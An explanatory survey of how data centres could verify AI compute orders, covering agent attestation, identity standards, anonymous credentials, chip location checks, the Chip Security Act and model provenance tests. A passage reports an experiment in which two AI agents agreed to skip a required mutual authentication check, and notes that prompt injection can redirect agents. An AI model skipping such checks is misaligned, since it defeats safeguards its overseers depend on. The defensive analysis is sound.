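Attesting the agent's code and weights would catch this substitution, because the new weights have a different hash. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) includes such a check in a simulation. Before an agent runs, a monitor compares its model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) with the approved versions, and refuses the request if anything differs. The monitor makes these comparisons within its own process and produces no signed report, so an outside data centre would have to trust the result. It also checks only once, when a request first arrives. The simulation therefore shows where a check could go, but provides little evidence that the check would be secure against an intruder who controls the machine.

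Sokolov's design would give the data centre signed evidence from the hardware and report it separately from the agent's permissions. An order could then be labelled both "authorised" and "contested" if the agent had permission to place it but the machine's measurements did not match the reference values. The data centre could freeze the testing agent's 15,000 remaining chip-hours without cancelling the company's other grants.

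Even if the measurements match, someone still has to test what the model can do, such as whether it can break into the booking system. Kurtz and Krawiecka use "capability attestation" for something narrower, a signed statement of the tools an agent may use, the data it may access and the constraints on it. This statement records permissions, and its value depends on how carefully the issuer examined the agent. They also suggest fixing the list of tools at startup and including it in the measurement, so that nobody can add a tool unnoticed. But tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read private files and send email can leak the files, even if neither tool has changed since it was approved.

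Measurement can establish even less about how an agent will behave. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that verifying a program's code comes close to verifying its behaviour if the program always follows the same path. But an agent chooses its path as it runs, and a prompt injection can redirect it without altering any file that the machine measured. They describe an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other. In one run, the agents agreed to skip one of the two checks, against their stated policy. One run can't show how often agents would do this, but a security check that agents can agree to skip is a poor one even if they rarely skip it. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that ordinary software outside the language model has to enforce such checks.

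Another response is to give the agent no standing authority over important actions. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026), the agent declares one action and receives a random identifier for it. It then collects signed statements from independent sources, each tied to that identifier. For a chip order, the finance department's system might confirm the balance and the weights' licensor might confirm that the licence is still valid. The agent receives a narrow permission only if the evidence satisfies a fixed rule. This scheme prevents the agent from reusing an earlier approval, but Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that it doesn't prevent the agent from dividing a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate.

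### Standards work in 2026

OAuth 2.0 is a finished Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, and companies already use SPIFFE in production, but the texts that apply them to AI agents are still drafts. Kasselman and colleagues first submitted their proposal as individuals, which anyone can do. By September 2026, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change. An early version that Otsuka and colleagues reviewed had only the words "TODO Security" in place of a security analysis.

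Other proposals have less standing. Sharif's framework is an individual draft from April 2026, with an expiry date of 6 October. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) is another individual draft, with an expiry date of 1 September. An August draft by Carleton (2026) builds on the adopted proposal. It would let a platform vouch for the agents it hosts, so that a data centre could accept a new agent without registering it first. This is convenient for short-lived agents, but the data centre would have to trust the platform's description of them.

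NIST is at an earlier stage. On 5 February 2026 it published the initial public draft of a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), with comments due by 2 April. In it, NIST asks basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, whether to tie it to particular hardware, and how to revoke its keys. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary of them, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes the demonstration project as "potential". NIST's guidance on protecting tokens, NISTIR 8587, is also a draft. To accept the two agents' orders now, a data centre would have to agree a format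 for budgets and delegation chains with each customer.

### Proving one fact about a customer

A data centre that can trace a delegation chain learns a lot about its customer, including how many agents the customer runs and when each project starts. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that tokens carry as little identifying information as possible. Anonymous credentials can reduce that information further.

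An issuer checks facts about the holder and signs them. The holder keeps the signed credential and sends each service a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid signature on facts that meet some condition. A company registry could sign the Singapore company's name, its shareholders and the location of its ultimate parent. The company could then prove that its parent is outside the countries on the US list without revealing its name or shareholders. It makes a new proof each time, so two data centres can't match the proofs to each other, a property called *unlinkability*. A provider with a legal duty to investigate its customers would still have to decide whether the registry's checks were good enough.

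*Personhood credentials*, which Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024, let users show an online service that they are real people without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the person appears under a different pseudonym at each service. Neither the services nor the issuer can connect the pseudonyms, even by working together. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to three Chinese developers would have been much harder to open if each had needed a different person's credential. But people can sell or lend their credentials or give them to AI agents, so an account's current user may be software or a person other than the one the issuer verified. The credentials are also of little use for large compute orders, which come from companies.

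Both kinds of credential need an issuer that has checked the relevant facts. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to create credentials from records that nobody has signed for the purpose. These "privately inferred credentials" come from a language model running in a trusted execution environment. Software in this protected area logs in to approved websites with the user's permission and fetches documents. The model reads them and answers a fixed question, and the system signs the answer and a record of the sources. The verifier receives the answer, the question and the source record but not the documents. The company could use such a system to certify that no shareholder from a listed country appoints a majority of its board. That fact may be spread across several legal documents, which would make it hard for a fixed program to find.

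A genuine document can still mislead the model. Breckenridge and colleagues tested a credential for product expertise on real Amazon purchase records and found that a modest budget for extra purchases could noticeably change the score. A company could rearrange its shareholdings just before the check and reverse the change afterwards. The user must also trust whoever supplies the model, because the model might hide private information in the wording of its answers. Restricting the permitted answers limited this leak in the tests, so a yes-or-no question about ownership is safer than a request for a written assessment. Anyone who compromises the protected hardware can issue false credentials that remain valid after the hardware is repaired.

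### Revocation and usage limits

Unlinkable credentials are harder to revoke, because a service normally has to recognise a revoked credential when it appears again, and unlinkability is supposed to prevent that. They also make it harder to limit a customer's use, because the service is not supposed to be able to tell which requests came from the same customer.

The simplest compromise is to make credentials expire quickly. If the registry reissues them monthly, it can refuse to renew one whose holder has been bought by a restricted firm, but the old credential may work for up to a month. For faster revocation, the registry can publish an encoded list of cancelled credentials and require each holder to prove in zero knowledge that its own is not listed. This requires the registry to know which company to exclude, but a data centre that discovers abuse by an anonymous customer has no name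 to report. Some schemes therefore let a trustee recover the name under agreed conditions, which makes the customer's privacy depend on the trustee.

A pseudonym is enough to enforce limits at one service. The holder's software computes it from a secret in the credential and the service's name, so it stays the same at that service and differs at every other. A data centre can therefore count a customer's chip-hours and ban the pseudonym. But a company that divides its order between six data centres will have six unrelated pseudonyms, so nobody can add up its total chip-hours.

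Numbered allowances can enforce a limit across providers. If a company may use 2.8 million chip-hours a year before it has to identify itself, and each allowance covers 10,000, it gets 280 allowances. For each one, the company's software computes a serial number from the company's secret, the year and a counter, and proves that the counter is between 1 and 280 without revealing the counter. All the data centres send the serial numbers to a shared register, which rejects any repeated number, so the company can't reuse an allowance. Serial numbers from different allowances look unrelated, so the register can enforce the total without revealing which orders come from the same company. Breckenridge and colleagues leave such functions to other systems and name zk-creds as one that supports anonymous usage limits and revocation. The limit holds only if each real owner gets one credential, so shell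 companies remain a problem.

Investigations are harder to reconcile with privacy than limits are. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a useful audit log connects events over time, while privacy requires keeping them unconnected, and they found no framework that achieves both. They add that zero-knowledge proofs don't hide when a proof took place or which service requested it. Payments and network addresses can also identify a customer. Numbered allowances could still offer real privacy to a student renting eight chips, but a company renting 4,000 chips for sixty days would be easy to recognise from the size of the order alone.

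## Which chip it is and where it is

A customer can pass every check on its owners and agents and still rent smuggled chips. Suppose the Malaysian data centre tells the US government that the 4,000 chips in the order are in Kuala Lumpur, where their export licence requires them to stay. The data centre is claiming that the chips are genuine, that they are the specific chips the licence covers, and that they are in Kuala Lumpur.

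Each claim can be false in a different way. A maker's signature can expose cheaper chips that a counterfeiter has relabelled. A list of individual chips can reveal that the data centre has sent the licensed chips to Shenzhen and refilled its racks with genuine chips of the same model from a reseller. A measurement of distance can reveal that chips have left the country even if the data centre still holds the right certificates and serial numbers for them.

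### Estimates of smuggling

Policymakers care about location mainly because smugglers take restricted chips to China. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips there in 2024 and 2025. Any such figure is uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Court cases and journalists have revealed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum for the total. The true total is twice that minimum if those schemes account for half of all smuggling, and ten times if they account for a tenth.

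Trade records give a separate clue. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, but trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and company data as well, and found that restricted chips were probably still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

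In the typical smuggling scheme, a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. BIS relies on tips, licence data and occasional overseas checks, and loses track of most chips after the first sale.

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) contrasts this with Huang's testimony to the Senate on 3 December 2026. Huang has now said that some of Nvidia's chips did reach China despite the restrictions, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The remaining disagreement is about how much smuggling there is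 and what to do about it.

### Device keys and chip registries

A chip maker can give every chip its own private key by burning it into microscopic fuses during manufacture, which nobody can reset. A protected circuit on the chip signs messages with the key but does not let software read it. A relabelled cheap chip has no key certified by the maker, so it would fail a test that requires a signature from one. James Petrie, a compute security specialist quoted by Transformer, says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the key that location checks would need.

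The key also distinguishes between chips of the same model, but it doesn't show which of them the licence covers. That requires a registry. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne for the think tank IAPS, describes one. Each entry might hold the chip's serial number, the company that bought it and the country where it should be. Mobile networks do something similar when they compare a phone's identity number with a list of stolen phones.

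A registry is accurate only if it is updated when chips change hands. If the data centre sells 500 of its chips to a firm in Thailand and nobody reports the sale, the registry will still list them in Kuala Lumpur, and an honest new owner would look like a smuggler. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it is sold. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

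Some chips derive their key from a *physical unclonable function*, a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. One kind uses memory cells that each settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Every chip has its own pattern, which is nearly the same at each start, and error correction repairs the few cells that change. The chip can therefore rebuild its key at each start instead of storing it, so a thief who examines an unpowered chip under a microscope finds no key. Even the maker cannot deliberately build a second chip with the same pattern. However, the key exists in the chip while it is running, and an attacker who reads it then can copy it.

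### Locating a chip by signal timing

Satellite positioning is unreliable for locating chips because the signals are weak inside data centres and easy to fake. IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers faked them with about $200 of equipment. Location checks based on signal travel time are harder to fake because they rely on the speed of light.

1. A *landmark server*, a computer whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
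2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, say after 10 milliseconds.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's certificate and finds the chip in the registry.
5. The verifier halves the time, because the signal travelled both ways, and multiplies it by the signal's speed. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so five milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark. At the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond, the limit is 1,000 km.

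If the landmark is in Singapore, both circles contain Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but neither reaches mainland China, more than 2,000 km away. The verifier has ruled out the country that matters most without finding the chip's address.

The 10 milliseconds include the time the chip takes to sign. If the verifier subtracted two milliseconds for this, the circle would shrink to 1,200 km at vacuum speed, but an attacker with a faster way to sign could then appear closer than it was. Leaving the signing time in is safer, though it makes the circle larger.

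Several landmarks can narrow the area where a chip could be. Penang is about 600 km from Singapore. If the chip answers landmarks in both cities within five milliseconds, and signals travel at fibre speed, it is within 500 km of each city. It must therefore be where two circles of that radius, one around each city, overlap. The overlap is about 400 km wide and 800 km long, with Kuala Lumpur near the middle. Each further landmark may rule out another part of it.

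The verifier has to choose which signal speed to assume. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, but a radio link can be faster than fibre. Real internet traffic is slower than both, partly because it takes indirect routes. IAPS gives the example of a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. After some experiments with real network timings, Brass and Aarne thought that a test using the vacuum speed might fail to confirm a chip's true location in more than half of cases. Assuming a typical internet speed would reduce these failures, but an owner with a private fibre line could then make a chip seem closer than it is.

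Location is harder to verify near a border, because a chip's reply must arrive sooner to rule out the neighbouring country. Qingdao in China is about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark beside a Seoul data centre would need a reply within four milliseconds to show that the chip is not in Qingdao, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so the limit there would be less than 0.7 milliseconds. A few landmarks per continent would therefore be enough for some data centres but useless for those too close to a border.

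### Delay works in one direction

An owner can delay a reply but cannot send the correct one before the nonce arrives. A chip in Shenzhen can therefore seem farther from Singapore than it is, but it cannot seem as close as Kuala Lumpur. A slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved, since a 40-millisecond reply could come from a chip 4,000 km away by fibre or from one next door on a congested line. A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, broken or not yet unpacked. Congestion only adds delay, so the verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest time, but someone has to investigate a chip that never replies quickly.

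### Copied keys and chip fingerprints

All of this assumes that only the chip can produce its signature. If a smuggler copies the key into a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer can answer the landmark with the correct timing and signature while the chip works in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each nonce to the chip, about 2,500 km away, which would add nearly 17 milliseconds to the round trip even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

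An owner can spend months trying to extract the chip's key without supervision. But the smuggler has to repeat the work for every chip, unless one flaw exposes the keys of a whole product line. Because of the risk of extraction, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to identify a GPU, the usual kind of AI chip, by its physical characteristics instead of its key. In small tests, their method recognised the same chip again with up to 100% accuracy.

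*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes in more detail how a customer could fingerprint a rented chip. A GPU contains many small processors, and each takes a slightly different time to reach each part of the memory. The customer's program measures and maps these times. The map barely changed on one chip during six hours under full load. A classifier then distinguished that chip from another with 100% accuracy, without any key from the manufacturer.

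However, the two chips were different products, with 170 and 188 of these processors, so counting the processors would also have told them apart. A dishonest provider is more likely to swap a chip for another of the same model. Alpay and Alpay did not test this case and rely on earlier research instead.

Alpay and Alpay also tested whether response times could show where a chip is. For a chip in a commercial data centre, 169 measuring points around the world recorded how long the machine took to answer. They discarded one reading because it was physically impossible. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed site and ruled out all 11 false sites they tried. An older chip, with no measuring point so close by, was located to within 270 km. This is good evidence that timing can work over the ordinary internet when there are enough measuring points.

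The link between the fingerprint and the location is weaker. The measuring points timed replies from a network port on the host machine, so the GPU itself did not have to answer. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer those probes and forward the GPU test to the original chip in Shenzhen. Since the GPU test takes seconds, an extra few dozen milliseconds would be easy to miss. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint defeats relays because a substitute chip cannot reproduce the original's map, but this does not seem to catch a relay to the original chip. They concede that an operator can cut the power or refuse the test, and that attestation from protected hardware is stronger where it is available.

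### Comparing the methods

CSET assessed five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation covered satellite positioning, clues from nearby networks, and timing. An acceptable method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

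The table compares some of these methods. IAPS gives the precision and the cost of cheating for the geolocation methods, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes the weakness of video.

| Method | What it can locate | A way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | A receiver, to within 3–100 metres | False satellite signals, for about $200 |
| Clues from nearby networks | A device, to within 50–500 metres | Misleading network data, for under $120 |
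| Signal timing | A chip, to within 10–1,000 km | A copied key |
| Video inspection | The equipment on camera | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Physical inspection | Each chip the inspector examines | Moving chips before an expected visit |

The most precise methods of locating a chip are among the easiest to fake. For export controls, reliable evidence that a chip is somewhere in Malaysia is usually more useful than an address its owner could have invented.

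Estimates of the cost of timing vary. Brass and Aarne thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A system that only had to exclude China might need fewer landmarks. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips with landmarks on ordinary Google cloud servers, so the network may not need much new equipment.

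Even the higher figure is small compared with the value of the chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes one scheme that took more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that price, the 4,000 chips in Kuala Lumpur would be worth about $150 million.

CSET's researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to calculate what each approach would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Tavenner reports that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing. This is a strong result for timing, but it could be misleading if the scenarios all share a wrong assumption. For example, nobody has good data on how many smugglers would copy keys.

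CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, told Tavenner that no one can know how much smuggling the checks would deter. Avellar adds that timing reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because chips must be connected to reply. Smuggling often happens at this stage. If the chips go from the port to Shenzhen without being turned on in Malaysia, the first sign of trouble is that they fail to report.

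Timing therefore works best as an easy first check. If 3,900 of the 4,000 chips respond quickly, an inspector can spend the day looking for the other 100 instead of counting all 4,000.

### The Chip Security Act

BIS could require these checks under a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, among others, sponsored the House version. A House committee approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding the text to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

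Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered AI data-centre chips going to or moving within a foreign country. The mechanism has to help show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another that Commerce names. It could be any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
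- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, one of its subsidiaries or another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- timing through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- another method, or combination of methods, that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could comply with the bill without using signal timing to locate chips, though press accounts often describe the bill as a tracking mandate. If Commerce accepts company statements, it will again be relying on the word of the party under scrutiny, although US companies must also certify that they keep continuous control of the chips. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and could waive them if they put US firms at too great a disadvantage. The bill does not direct Commerce to require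 hardware changes or a remote off switch, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

Commerce would also be allowed, but not required, to keep a registry of each chip's location and current end user. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the registry should be compulsory because later international agreements could use it too. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could know when to move its chips. This is a serious weakness, but Commerce could fix it by requiring surprise visits in its regulations.

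The bill became weaker as it moved through Congress. The 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to impose the first requirements. The March 2026 committee text, which Rehman quotes, extended this to a year but required the final rule to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm. Under the June text, the rule "may" include this duty but does not have to. That change matters more than the delay because a chip that stops replying is often the only clue that timing provides, and BIS can't use it unless someone reports it.

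The Chip Security Act had not become law by 9 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the text includes the Act. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the defence bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. Techkoll reports that Bloomberg expected Congress to approve the new export controls within days. The negotiators may have changed the Act's June wording, but if they kept the one-year deadline, the first requirements would be due around December 2027.

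### Nvidia's position

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives privately responded to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the remark.

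Foster sponsors the bill and is recalling a private conversation, so the remark is weak evidence by itself. But the H100 demonstration and the keys already in Nvidia's chips support the same conclusion. Calling a basic timing check "infeasible" therefore looks wrong, though nobody has tested such a system across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners include determined smugglers.

Nvidia has since adopted some tracking of its own. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where their chips are. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that a new compliance chief will report to Huang and the board. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*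 (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free. It also reports that Nvidia plans a national security team and will apply the November rule on remote access worldwide.

These commitments should help with a neocloud that says it has 4,000 chips but can account for only 3,000. They do less about a shell company that claims to be an ordinary business, or the university purchases that Kondi describes, because the requirement covers neoclouds. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, and it has a commercial reason to keep them. CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid such conflicts of interest.

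The industry also fears that tracking will drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Transformer reports that the Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Timing checks reveal a chip's approximate location but none of the data it processes. A suspicious government may not believe this if an American company says so, but it would have more reason to if an independent operator ran the checks and the technical standards were open.

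### Location and use

It is hard to tell who is using a chip from its location alone. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a GPU in Singapore could be serving a US cloud company or be part of a cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. It argues that drawing useful conclusions from location would need huge infrastructure and close international cooperation, and that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale.

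The argument about feasibility is insufficient because officials don't need to follow a diverted chip in real time. The chip has to stay in a data centre for months to be useful. One successful test a week would show that most of the 4,000 chips had not moved to China, as long as their keys were still secret.

The argument about use is correct. All 4,000 chips could pass a weekly location check in Kuala Lumpur while engineers in Shenzhen rented them over the internet. The checks would not detect the rental, because the chips would not have moved.

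## Where a model came from: signatures and descent

The Singapore company said it would start from weights licensed from another developer. The data centre has to examine the weights to check this, because the same 4,000 chips could just as easily load a stolen model. "Where the model came from" can mean that the files are exact copies of files someone has already inspected, that a particular publisher released them, or that the model *descends* from another, meaning that someone made it by changing the other model's weights.

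A hash can show that two files are the same, and a signature can show who released a file, but neither can show that one model descends from another. If a company trains a licensed model for one more step, the hash changes and the licensor's signature no longer matches, although almost all of the model is still the licensor's work.

### Signing a model

A model usually consists of weights split across several files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could pair new weights with an old tokenizer and every signature would still be valid. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, offers software that signs all these files as a unit. Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer led the work (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025).

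*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signing format, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains the reasons for it.

1. The software computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
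4. If the publisher uses the signing service Sigstore, the software also records the signature in a public log.
5. The recipient checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Sigstore reports that signing a 14-gigabyte model takes about two seconds and verifying it takes about two more. At that speed, each step would take about half a minute for the company's 200-gigabyte model.

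A publisher can sign with an ordinary long-lived key, but Sigstore uses short-lived certificates, as SPIFFE does for software agents, to limit the damage from a stolen key. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the account to a new key. The software signs the manifest, sends a record to the log and deletes the key. The log entry later proves that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

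The log only accepts additions. Every entry affects a hash that summarises the whole log, so anyone who had saved an earlier hash could tell if the operator altered an old entry. Developers can also watch the log for signatures someone else has made in their name. Josefsson (2026), in a mailing-list reply about verifying signatures, accepts that Sigstore depends on one central log but doesn't see this as a major problem, because outside monitors and witnesses watch it. However, the log doesn't check whether a signer has any right to the model. OMS also accepts bare keys and self-signed certificates, and signatures made with these need not appear in the log.

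The recipient still has to know whose signature to expect. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the recipient to enter the publisher's identity and the provider that vouches for it. A recipient who copies both from an impostor's download page will accept the impostor's signature.

### Records of how a model was built

An OMS signature covers the finished files but not the process that produced them. Supply-chain records can document that process. *in-toto* is a standard format for signed statements about software, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a record of the process and inputs used to produce a file. A model's signature, its SLSA record and a list of its components can all use the in-toto format, as ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post on the Sigstore project's page.

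Suppose the licensor has signed its base model, which has hash B. After training, the company signs a statement that training program T turned B and dataset D into a new model, M. An inspector who starts with M can follow the statement back to B and find the licensor's signature there. CoSAI calls this signature chaining. It also recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could swap the files in between.

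The company could still name the licensed model as its starting point when it had used a stolen one. Sigstore's demonstration generates the SLSA record through GitHub Actions or Google Cloud, so the developer doesn't have to write it by hand. A sixty-day run on 4,000 chips in Malaysia has no such build service, so an inspector would need evidence from the run itself. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) wrote that they knew of no working system that carried cryptographic proof from the training data to a model's answers.

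### Adoption

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, had also integrated OMS by July, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). The signing software still had an "alpha" label in October, when Sigstore released *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

NVIDIA illustrates its "signed" badge with Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The badge shows that a customer has the files NVIDIA published, but only a signature from Meta would show that Meta confirms these are the weights it trained.

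Most public models have much weaker records. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million repositories in July 2026. Its field for naming a parent model is optional and unverified, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the site's models document no parent. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which included Hugging Face, found that requiring signatures increased their number and that dedicated tools improved their quality. If the same holds for OMS, good signing tools alone won't get most models signed.

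### Comparing weights

When the records of a model's origin are missing or not trusted, a statistical test on its weights can provide evidence of whether it descends from another model. Training starts from random numbers, which leave traces in the weights that later training does not erase. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models started from separate sets of random numbers.

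Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units in an arbitrary order. Shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. The test matches every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. If the models are unrelated, any matching is as likely as any other. If one descends from the other, each unit tends to match the unit in the same position. With only ten units, all ten would match by position by chance about once in 3.6 million tries. The p-value is the probability that unrelated models would match by position at least as well as the two being tested, and a very small one is strong evidence that the models are related.

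Zhu and colleagues tried this on the 210 possible pairs among 21 public models of the same design and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor, Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2. It did not falsely link two models that the team trained on the same data from different random starts.

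An attacker can defeat this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues have a more robust version that handles shuffling, different model designs and even layers retrained from scratch, but its error rate rests on experiments, not a proof. Both versions need the weights of both models, and neither shows which model came first.

The modelDNA tool makes such comparisons by reading only 100–300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes. In a test on 13 models with documented parents and 107 unrelated pairs, it identified every parent correctly and flagged none of the unrelated pairs. With only 107 unrelated pairs tested, the false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%. Even at 1%, checking 2.9 million unrelated models against one suspected parent would produce 29,000 false alarms.

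In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models.

### Comparing answers

Outsiders can't read the weights of a model that a company offers only as an online service, but they can compare its answers with those of other models. In the test that Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) describe in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, the tester sends random prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and a set of unrelated "control" models, and counts how often the suspect produces the same next token as each of them. If, for example, the suspect agrees with the parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts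 and with the closest control on 1,200, the tester concludes that the suspect descends from the parent, because chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

Nikolić and colleagues ran the tester on more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of its positive verdicts were correct, and it found 80–90% of the derived models. The conditions were favourable because the models were small and nobody was trying to hide their origin. Most models in the larger collection were also derived from others, so a regulator screening mostly independent models should expect a larger share of positive verdicts to be wrong. Accuracy also depended on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, fewer than 10% of positive verdicts in the larger collection were correct. With more prompts, the tester found more derived models but also produced more false alarms, because models with similar training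 data resemble each other.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using the order of the training data. Models retain text from late in training better than text from early on. If the original developer shuffled its data, an independent model should not assign systematically higher probabilities to the later texts, however similar its own data was. The tester therefore measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each text and checks whether it rises with the text's place in the original training order.

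In tests on over 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was about one in 100 million or less in all but six cases. The tester needs the order of the original model's training data, which many developers won't want to disclose. The tester also needs the suspect model's token probabilities, or enough of its answers to estimate them. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could show an outside examiner only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

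### A quantised copy

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so a model fits on cheaper hardware. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who quantise and redistribute models now influence much of what ordinary users can run. A 4-bit copy of the company's model would take up about 50 gigabytes. It would have a new hash, and the licensor's signature would not cover it, but it would still descend from the licensor's model.

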